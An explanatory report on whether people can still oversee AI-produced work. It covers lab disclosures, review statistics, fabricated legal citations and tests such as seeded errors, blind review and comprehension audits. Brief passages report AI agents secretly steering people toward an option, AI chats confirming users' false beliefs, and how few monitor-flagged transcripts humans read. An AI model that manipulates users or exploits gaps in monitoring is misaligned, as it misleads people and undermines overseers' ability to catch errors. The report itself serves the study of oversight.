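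This could be harmless. The line counts include software-generated files and code copied from other libraries, which few people would read closely. Many projects now use AI reviewers, and if one has already pointed out the small mistakes, a person has less to add. The study counts only comments attached to particular lines, so it misses a reviewer who writes one careful summary. More worryingly, people may be skimming long changes and commenting on the few lines that catch their eye.

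A project could trace later bugs back to the changes that introduced them, then check whether long changes that drew no comment caused more bugs than similar ones that did. Bodkin and colleagues cite research from 2014 which found that participation in code review predicts how many defects appear after release. People wrote nearly all the code then, so the relationship may have changed. Bodkin and colleagues also accept that review figures, whether falling or steady, do not prove how good people's understanding is.

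### Why people may ask fewer questions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were asking colleagues for help less often. Attendance at several teams' office hours, where researchers could bring problems with experiments, declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. It attributes the decline to coding agents, which its staff find very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure.

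That explanation is plausible, and much of the decline is probably an improvement. A researcher who asks an agent why a program will not start gets an answer sooner and can easily tell whether the answer worked. It would be more worrying if people stopped asking why an experiment left out half the data, or what would make its conclusion wrong. A count of posts does not separate these questions from requests to restart a server. OpenAI could sort a sample of old and new posts by type to see which disappeared, then check whether the agents' answers to the harder questions were right.

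Colleagues also learn from the questions they are asked. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one employee describes how small favours, such as helping someone get a script to run, used to create "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster, but the colleague who would have helped no longer hears about the script. If that colleague later has to review the project, they will know less about its background.

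### When people cannot explain what they approved

A reviewer who cannot explain a piece of work may still have judged it well at the time. A developer who approved a change in January may have forgotten it by June, as they might a colleague's code. In a large team, someone else may know that part of the system. The inability to explain a change is more serious if nobody could have explained it on the day it went in, or if people explain AI-written work much less well than colleagues' work of the same age and complexity.

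Some staff at AI labs report such difficulties. The same Anthropic report quotes an employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who "barely" looks at raw code and believes that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, some of the company's engineers worry about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output, while others welcome the chance to think at a higher level.

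These people know the work firsthand and have little obvious reason to exaggerate their own confusion. But a few quotations cannot show how common the experience is, and none of these statements was accompanied by a test of the speaker's understanding. Selsam may understand an experiment well from its design and results without reading the code, or may have missed an error visible only in the code.

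### What AI laboratories disclose

AI laboratories use AI heavily in their own work and have started to publish figures on it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic believes this second figure overstates the real gain in productivity because it measures only the quantity of code.

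In September, Campbell (2026) reported a broader measure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues add that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. They point out that the definition does not require the person to understand what they approve.

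Anthropic also says that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. Human engineers had let those bugs through, so the tool adds something to human review, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

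According to Anthropic, staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, even on the hardest tasks. The company treats this as evidence that the code works. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic counts a session as successful when another Claude model judges that the agent clearly did the job without needing correction, so a session can count as a success if both the engineer and the judging model miss an error. Claude has also improved greatly on independent tests, so better AI probably explains much of the rise. To rule out weaker checking as another cause, Anthropic would need to re-examine some of the uncorrected sessions.

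Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers had 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work running for every day of human work. A researcher with that average load who checked agent work for two hours a day would have about five minutes for each hour of it. Some of that hour may need no attention, for example when the agent is waiting for a program to finish.

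OpenAI also reports that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so people were still steering much of the longer work. But the figure doesn't show how much they understood, since a person who intervened may have traced a subtle fault or just told the agent that the program had crashed. The figure also excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include many of those that people find hardest to judge.

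None of these figures measures whether staff understand the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people can oversee agents' actions and intervene in them. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

Giving outsiders access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely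 on METR's judgement about material on which experts might disagree.

### Errors that reach the public

Courts have provided the longest public record of unchecked AI work. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. By late 2025 it listed more than 500, and he was adding several a day.

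A fabricated citation is unusually clear evidence that someone failed to check it, because anyone who searched for the case would have found that it did not exist. A lawyer doesn't need rare expertise to run that search, so fabricated citations are much weaker evidence that people had lost the ability to check. Many also come from people who represented themselves and may never have known how to look up a case. Errors that take more skill to spot, such as citing a real judgment that does not support the argument, are less likely to end up in the database.

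The count cannot show whether lawyers have become more careless. It would also rise if more lawyers used AI while each checked as carefully as before, or if judges and opposing lawyers became more suspicious. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year.

Consultants have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a 237-page report on the welfare system. Fahn and Li recount that the report contained apparent AI errors, including references to nonexistent papers and a misattributed legal quotation. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, had noticed the problems after the government published the report.

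People also make mistakes in long reports, and the broad conclusions of this one may still have been sound. A mistyped page number would be an ordinary slip, but a reference to a paper that doesn't exist suggests that nobody tried to open it. Outsiders can't tell whether Deloitte asked anyone to check the references and, if so, whether that person lacked time, skipped the task or trusted an earlier check.

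Such work gets through for much the same reason that weak papers reach arXiv's moderators. AI makes fluent pages easy to produce, and Fahn and Li argue that a busy manager who still takes length and polish as signs of effort may therefore approve work that nobody has examined. They also report that people check less carefully when an algorithm has already made a first check. That is a reason for caution about automated reviewers like Anthropic's, although the tool may catch more problems than people miss by checking less carefully.

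A lack of publicly known errors is poor evidence of good oversight. Rudge could find the errors in Deloitte's report because the government had published it and he knew the subject. Most consultants' reports stay inside the organisation that paid for them, where the only readers may be people who lack the time or knowledge to object.

### Why satisfaction is a poor sign

Companies often ask users to rate AI output, but high ratings may not mean the output is good. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, distort their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion that others were persecuting them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand,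 but users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm.

The ratings changed when there were signs of actual harm. Users who appeared to have acted against their values, or on a judgement that was not really theirs, gave lower ratings than average, and some had expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. This makes sense, because people have no reason to be dissatisfied with a false claim until they discover it is false.

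The study is limited as evidence about oversight because an AI system judged which conversations were potentially harmful, only some users leave ratings, and the problems were most common in personal matters such as relationships. A programmer rating code may be more critical, and will at least notice if it does not run. But the same difficulty arises whenever the user cannot see the fault. For example, a tenant who receives a clear, friendly but wrong explanation of a lease will probably be pleased with it until the landlord points out the mistake.

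High ratings may reflect good work. To check, a company could have an expert review a few hundred rated answers, then compare the ratings of the correct answers with those of the incorrect ones. If the ratings are about equal, they show that customers like the answers, but the company still needs another way to find out how many are correct.

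## Tests that reveal lost judgement

To find out what its reviewers miss, an organisation has to compare their verdicts with answers it knows or can establish another way. Reviewers' own estimates of their ability may be of little use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their test scores, and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three studies came from one research programme and tested general knowledge of AI, so the figure may not apply to people who check AI work. Verí also found no validated test that covers all the skills a person needs to supervise an AI agent, such as limiting its permissions and recovering from its mistakes. Organisations therefore have to build their own tests, and they can choose from several kinds.

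| Test | What the organisation does | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Hides known errors in ordinary work | Its record of what it changed |
| Unaided check | Asks a person to explain or repair work with the AI off | An examiner who has studied the work |
| Blind second review | Has an expert judge the same items without seeing the first verdict | The expert |
| Override scoring | Checks whether reviewers were right to accept or overrule the AI | Later evidence or a panel |
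| Defect retrospective | Traces known defects back to the people who approved them | The defect itself |

### Seeded errors

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses AI to write patient leaflets, which its pharmacists check. To test the pharmacists, the company would:

1. Take leaflets that experts have confirmed as correct and put an error in some of them, for example by changing a dose or deleting a warning.
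2. Record each change and have a second expert confirm that it is a real error.
3. Mix the altered leaflets, and some unaltered ones, into the pharmacists' normal work.
4. Count how many altered leaflets the pharmacists reject, and how many of the correct ones.
5. Remove every seed that they missed before a leaflet reaches a patient.

If the pharmacists catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, their hit rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they caught 60 of 100, the hit rate would be the same and the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%.

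The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors they missed. Suppose they found 30 real errors in the AI's leaflets during the same period. If they catch real errors at the same rate as seeded ones, those 30 are 60% of the total:

real errors = 30 ÷ (12/20) = 50

They therefore missed about 20, although the interval for the hit rate would allow anything from 8 to 48.

This holds only if the seeds are as hard to spot as real errors. If the pharmacists catch 60% of the seeds but only 30% of the real errors, then the 30 real errors they caught were out of 100, and they missed 70.

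To show that anyone has lost skill, the company has to repeat the test with seeds of similar difficulty, because one round of seeding cannot show a decline. A fall from 12 catches in 20 to 8 in 20 could easily be chance, but a fall from 60 in 100 to 40 in 100 probably would not be.

The method began with SAGE, a US air-defence system that added artificial aircraft to operators' radar screens to keep them alert and measure their performance. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg suggested doing the same for programmers by adding bugs to their code. Harlan Mills of IBM developed the idea into a way of estimating how many real bugs remained. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* teaches this estimation method and warns that people may forget to remove the added bugs.

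*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested whether seeded and real bugs are equally hard to find. The researchers took 17 programs that different programmers had written to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one seeded bug each. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran before it failed, which may differ from how easily a person would notice the bug in the code. Both seeded and real bugs ranged from easy to very hard, which supports comparing them. But bugs of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and occasionally a seeded bug corrected a real one.

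The planted errors also need to include the kinds that matter. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. People may also find omissions hard to spot, so a pharmacy that plants only wrong doses would not learn whether its pharmacists notice a missing warning. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

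*EduPanel* (2026) measured both hits and false alarms when experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so a tester could make the same experts look much better or worse by changing the size of the errors.

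### Fictional weapons at airports

Airport security provides the best evidence on how well seeding works in practice. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration system that adds fictional guns and other threats to screeners' X-ray images and records how the screeners respond. Many airports now use such systems.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these fictional threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. In covert tests at the airport, people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners caught 79% of the items. Screeners who did better on the fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. Those with a hit rate one standard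 deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

However, screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the threats in covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of fictional threats probably won't catch 90% of real ones. Seeding is therefore better for comparing reviewers, or tracking them over time, than for measuring how many real errors they catch. The estimate that the pharmacists missed 20 real errors could easily be too low.

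Comparing individuals also takes many seeds. In the earlier years, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, and that took between 159 and 324 seeds per screener. A reviewer who sees seeds as rarely as these screeners did would have to check about 3,400 items to see 100 seeds.

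Once the average hit rate reached about 90%, most screeners scored close to the maximum, which made it hard to tell them apart by score. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year. The system did not record false alarms separately from other rejections, so the study could not calculate sensitivity.

Some fictional threats also look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports visible flaws in about one image in six. In one, a bomb appears to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. When 83 screeners examined 600 images, they more easily spotted threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them. The effect was small, and removing this clue would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Errors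 planted in text could have a similar problem, for example if the only sentence with an error is the only one a person wrote.

Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so reviewers may do better during a month of seeding than in the rest of the year. Baggage screeners who never meet a real threat may assume a suspicious bag is safe once the system reports that it has not added anything.

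In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose a seeding test, which plants flaws in the work of a company's AI agents and measures how many get past both its automated monitors and its staff. They say AI companies have not published such a test of their own human reviewers. They note that US regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They expect seeding tests to overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

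The proposed measure would show whether the whole system works, but little about the people in it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people read about 50. Few planted flaws would therefore reach a person. To test its staff, the company would have to put flaws directly among the transcripts they read, and at two a week it would need almost a year to plant 100.

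### Checks with the AI switched off

An unaided check tests what a person understands or can do without AI. Lin and colleagues suggest that a programmer might diagnose a planted bug, explain what must always be true for a program to work, or trace a past failure to its cause. A doctor might review a patient's chart that contains errors, or decide whether to call for help when some evidence is missing. The AI must be off because a person who can consult it may repeat its explanation without being able to reason about the problem. The person can still use other tools, such as manuals.

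Seeded errors measure what reviewers catch during ordinary work, while an unaided check measures what they can do when they know they are being watched. It is useful to have both because a programmer who can diagnose a bug in the unaided check but approves similar bugs at work may need more time or fewer interruptions, whereas one who fails both needs to learn more about the code.

An unaided check can also be unfair to someone who works well with AI. A programmer who cannot find a bug alone may reliably find it by asking an AI system the right questions. Failing the check shows that the programmer depends on the AI, which matters most if the AI may be unavailable or wrong in a way those questions would not reveal.

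Lin and colleagues warn that people give stock answers when checks always use the same questions, especially if their employer rewards speed. They suggest asking about the specific task, and only when the work is unfamiliar or high-stakes.

### A second opinion from someone who has not seen the first

In a blind second review, an independent expert judges a sample of items without knowing what the first reviewer or the AI decided. The expert should have the original documents and enough time to use them. A third person can settle any disagreements.

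Suppose an insurer's reviewer rejects 40 of 1,000 AI-drafted claim decisions and approves the rest. An expert checks all 40 rejections and agrees with 36, then checks a random 200 of the 960 approved decisions and finds that three, or 1.5%, are wrong. At that rate, the approved decisions would contain about 14 errors, so the reviewer caught 36 out of roughly 50, a hit rate of 71%.

This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only three errors. The 95% interval for missed errors runs from about 5 to 41, which would put the hit rate anywhere from 88% down to 46%. Blind review uses real errors, so it avoids the problem of making planted errors realistic. But when errors are rare, the expert spends most of the time rereading sound work.

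For a long document with many errors, the overlap between the errors two reviewers find gives another estimate. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the first reviewer found 75% of the second's errors. At that rate, the first reviewer's 30 errors suggest a total of 40. Together the reviewers found 36, so they both missed about four. The calculation assumes that one reviewer finding an error does not make the other more or less likely to find it. Another 20 errors that neither has the knowledge to recognise would not affect the overlap, so the estimate would still be 40.

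The method also needs experts who can agree. The safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues initially agreed barely more often than chance, so a second opinion from one of them would be weak evidence of whether the first was right.

### Scoring decisions to overrule the AI

An override helps only if the AI was wrong. Organisations sometimes overlook this and treat a high rate of overrides as proof that people are thinking for themselves. To measure whether overrides help, an organisation has to find out the right answer for a sample of cases, including cases in which the reviewer accepted the AI's advice.

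Suppose an AI system recommends whether to grant each of 200 housing benefit applications, and a panel later establishes that 170 of the recommendations were right.

| Reviewer | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AI alone) | – | – | – | – | 170 (85%) |
| Reviewer A | 15 | 15 | 50% | 9% | 170 (85%) |
| Reviewer B | 11 | 1 | 37% | 1% | 180 (90%) |

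Reviewer A overrules the AI more than twice as often as Reviewer B and catches more of its errors, but introduces as many errors as they correct, so only Reviewer B improves the results. If the panel had examined only the overrides, it would have missed the 15 wrong recommendations A accepted and the 19 B accepted.

In some jobs, the outcome is visible for only one of the possible decisions. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can score its staff only on the loans they granted, unless a panel re-examines some of the refusals.

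Reviewers can notice an error and still leave their decision unchanged. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed much less with the planted errors than with the correct ratings, so they could often tell them apart. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%), so counting revisions alone would have made them look almost unable to tell the difference.

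Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving senior staff some deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many they reject. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. The proposed test would also need sound proposals, to count how often staff wrongly reject them.

### Working backwards from known defects

A defect retrospective starts with known errors. For each one, the organisation finds out who approved the work, what they could see and how long they had. It can then work out whether they lacked information, overlooked it or misunderstood it.

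*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes systematically comparing how often AI-produced work turns out to be defective under different levels of oversight. AI companies would have to label each piece of work with the oversight it received, since they may not be able to reconstruct that information later.

Comparing problem rates after close and quick review can mislead if riskier work gets closer review. Suppose 4% of closely reviewed changes to a program cause problems, compared with 2% of changes that got a quick look. Close review may still be effective if the team reserves it for changes that would otherwise have caused problems 10% of the time. A fairer test would randomly assign similar changes to close or quick review, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

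Retrospectives also take time and include only the defects that someone found, so they may miss those that cause no visible failure. Once people know what went wrong, they tend to think the reviewer should have noticed it. To guard against this, an organisation can mix the defective item with sound ones and give them to ten other reviewers without saying which is which. If eight of them also approve the defective item, replacing the original reviewer is unlikely to help.

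### How a comprehension audit works

The online shop's developer, who could not explain how the checkout worked, had a clean record until the day of the outage. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to find such gaps before anything goes wrong. They designed the audits for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Each audit covers a "contribution", a piece of work that a team is responsible for, such as adding a dataset or changing how a model learns. It might involve hundreds of runs by AI agents. The audit has five main steps:

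1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, either at random or because of a warning sign such as a drop in review comments.
2. They study the code, experiments and records of decisions without telling the team.
3. They call the team to a meeting, at notice too short for people to learn what they should already know. If the meeting does not take place by the deadline, the work goes on hold.
4. They question the team for up to about 90 minutes and follow up on the answers. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. People must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work.
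5. They grade the team's understanding and write a report, which the team can appeal against.

The depth of understanding that the team needs depends on the subject.

| Required understanding | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis behind them |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model and why it behaves as it does |

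A team passes if at least one member can answer for each important part, though no single person has to know everything. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has gaps in less important areas. It fails if it has a critical gap or a pattern of weak understanding in an important area.

After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses the authority to release its work and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals should not face discipline or a worse performance review.

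Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases. In one, a team has built software that runs many training experiments, scores the resulting models and passes the best one to other teams. The team explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if an experiment stops early, the leader answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. It actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished one could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every change and the software had passed its automatic tests.

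In the other case, an engineer sees a strange result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. When questioned, the engineer cannot justify leaving out the first. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer can explain what they did and recognises the weakness when the auditor points it out. A team can therefore pass an audit after approving unsound work. To learn whether the team would catch such work, the company would still need seeded errors or a second review.

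### How many audits are enough

If a fraction f of contributions would fail an audit, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − f. The probability that n of them all pass is (1 − f)^n, as long as the results are independent. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 16 audits have just under a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, and 17 have a 99.2% chance. Rarer failures take many more audits to find.

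| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Finding one failure in a small number of audits gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If exactly one of 17 random audits fails, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. If none fails, a company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 16%.

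The formula also assumes that auditors never make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the teams that should fail, the company needs 21 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance. Wrongly failing a team is a more serious problem. If auditors do this to 5% of the teams that understand their work, a company with no real failures still has a 58% chance of at least one failed audit in 17. A single failure is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but not proof of widespread decline.

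### Objections to comprehension audits

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. One of its goals is for auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found no gaps in understanding, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at finding problems.

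The limited tier requires no more knowledge than the rest of the industry has, which is a good answer to the possible objection that everyone would fail because nobody fully understands modern AI models. Bodkin and colleagues also accept that auditors may be lenient if they depend on the company for income or access. They suggest that an outside body choose and supervise the auditors, though few organisations have enough expertise to do the work.

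Staff could also study once they hear about the meeting. Short notice and unexpected questions make it harder to prepare, but a good engineer can learn a lot in two days. The auditors would then have to rely on old records and the engineer's honesty to establish what the team knew when it approved the work.

Audits could also make engineers scapegoats for a workload that leaves no time for understanding. Bodkin and colleagues respond that the whole team shares responsibility and that the company must not punish individuals. This would help, but a failed audit could delay an important product, and coworkers would know whose answers had caused the delay. Competition could lead companies to weaken the audits, so Bodkin and colleagues ultimately want regulators to require them.

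### When nobody knows the right answer

Seeding errors works even when the tester could not have found them. Someone can take a proof that a computer has verified, remove a necessary condition and know that the result is wrong, even if they cannot follow the argument. But the tester must start with work that is known to be sound. If an AI system writes a plan for making future AI systems safe, and experts cannot tell whether the plan would work, they also cannot tell whether a change has made it worse. An examiner could not grade an unaided check either, and Li and colleagues point out that adding reviewers with only the same information would not help.

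One substitute is to test reviewers on similar tasks that have known answers. For example, a laboratory could collect proposals for experiments that other researchers have run but not yet published, and ask its reviewers to predict which ones worked. This would test their judgement against results instead of other people's opinions. But the test can include only questions that somebody has already answered, and these are probably easier than the ones the laboratory most needs help with. A reviewer who gets 80% of the test right may do much worse on those, but a score no better than chance is still a good reason not to rely on a reviewer's judgement.

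The other substitute is to wait for the outcome. When reviewers approve a plan, they could record how likely they think it is to succeed. If a reviewer gives 100 plans a 95% chance each and 20 of them fail, the reviewer is overconfident. Someone who gave every plan an 80% chance would have been right on average but shown no ability to tell good plans from bad. The organisation also needs to check whether the plans that reviewers rated higher succeeded more often.

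Outcomes can take years to arrive, and by then both the reviewers and the AI may have changed. A reviewer who approves 40 plans a year, of which 5% fail, will see only about two failures a year, and some of those may be bad luck. Relying on outcomes is tolerable for investments or product designs, where an organisation can survive a few mistakes while it learns, but useless for decisions where the first clear sign of a mistake would be a disaster.

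## Whether better review procedures and legal duties restore oversight

An organisation whose reviewers miss too many errors has to work out why before it can choose a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies from research on automation and psychology, but report no trials of their own. The table groups the main remedies by the failure they address.

| Why reviewers miss errors | Remedies | What the remedies cannot do |
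|---|---|---|
| Their attention lapses | Deliberate friction, judging before seeing the AI's answer, breaks and rotation | Supply missing knowledge |
| Their skills fade | Regular practice without AI | Create time to check |
| They have too much to review | Fewer and better-chosen approval requests | Catch what the filter wrongly lets through |
| The work is beyond their expertise | Checks by a named expert | Make experts plentiful |
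| They have little reason to object | Personal accountability, an end to output targets | Supply time or knowledge |

A remedy may have no effect if it addresses the wrong failure. For example, the shop owner reviewing the tax treaty analysis could wait thirty seconds before approving it and still not know whether it is right.

### Slowing reviewers down

Deliberate friction makes reviewers think a little more before they approve an action. For example, software might show them the question "What evidence would change your mind?" before it lets an agent delete a database.

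In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, using 199 people who made decisions about meals. One design made people wait for the advice, another showed it only on request, and a third had them give their own answer first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice appeared with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a software company that competes for users has a reason to leave them out.

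Slowing people down by making them work something out may also teach them something, as it seems to have done for the novices in Sankaranarayanan's experiment who had to explain AI-written code. A delay or an extra click doesn't have this benefit.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who record their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer should be less open to its influence when forming that opinion. The evidence on whether this improves their judgments is mixed. In one study, physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's advice did no better than those who saw it straight away.

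The recorded answers are useful even if they don't improve decisions. If a hospital compares its radiologists' first answers with later diagnoses and finds that the radiologists' accuracy fell from 85% to 70% over two years, it has evidence that they are getting worse at reading scans unaided. It could collect these answers on only a random tenth of scans to keep most of the time the AI saves.

### Asking for approval less often

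Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent take routine steps alone, automating checks of simple properties, and saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later, which gives some idea of how much this could help.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them dangerous. A filter shows the user only the ten riskiest, and these include the dangerous one 90% of the time. If the user is as alert as Anthropic's testers were early on, they will refuse the dangerous request 15% of the time (0.9 × 17%), which is three times better than before but still poor. If clearer descriptions and more time raised the refusal rate for dangerous requests the user sees from 17% to 60%, they would refuse it 54% of the time (0.9 × 60%). Most of the improvement would therefore have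 to come from describing requests more clearly and giving users more time for each, which is easier when there are fewer requests.

Another proposal is for the agent to finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes at once. The user can then see how the changes fit together, but may review a large batch superficially. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, changes became much longer and received fewer comments each.

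### Rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. But a reviewer who rotates in does not know what the agent has been doing and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, may need time to catch up before taking over.

Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills needed to check its output. Margondai and colleagues compare it to pilots' recurrent manual training and recommend scheduling it rather than relying on individuals to do it on their own initiative. They cite research on automated cockpits which found that pilots' hand-flying skills stayed largely intact, while their ability to track the situation and diagnose failures declined. If this holds elsewhere, programmers would do better to practise tracing unfamiliar faults than typing routine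 code.

Evidence from schools also suggests that the design of AI tools matters. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) cites an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but worse on an exam taken without it. A version that withheld answers largely avoided this harm. However, students are still acquiring skills, so the experiment does not show how much practice experienced professionals need to keep theirs.

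Reviewers could also practice on the AI's mistakes. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI system evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A company could get this benefit without using a worse system by regularly showing reviewers a sample of its own system's errors.

### Making reviewers answerable

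Accountability, meaning that reviewers expect to justify their decisions, could help when they miss problems they could have found by checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that professional pilots in classic simulator studies made errors about 55% of the time in such scenarios.

In *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had students and commercial pilots fly simulated missions with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that an employer can create the effect, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) is better evidence because the researchers chose what each participant was accountable for. Making people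 accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias.

Accountability cannot help much when people have no way to tell that the advice is wrong. Having money at stake raised accuracy only slightly in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

It can also work against oversight if the employer rewards the wrong thing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work is approved. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that organisations need someone who can overrule the AI but tend to penalise the person who does.

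### Checks by a named expert

When users lack the knowledge to judge AI output, someone else can check it for them. Dang and Nguyen studied this in a first-year economics course at a UK university. The lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to generate podcasts, question-and-answer lists, and study guides from the course documents. A tutor whom the students knew checked everything against those documents and regenerated sections that were vague or didn't match them. The university then released the materials with the tutor's name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

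Only the second half of the course had these materials, and only in 2024/25. Each half counted for 50 marks in the final exam, and 85 students took the course each year.

| Half of the course | Average mark, 2023/24 | Average mark, 2024/25 | Students below 30 marks, 2023/24 | Students below 30 marks, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | 6 | 16 |
| Second (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | 20 | 9 |

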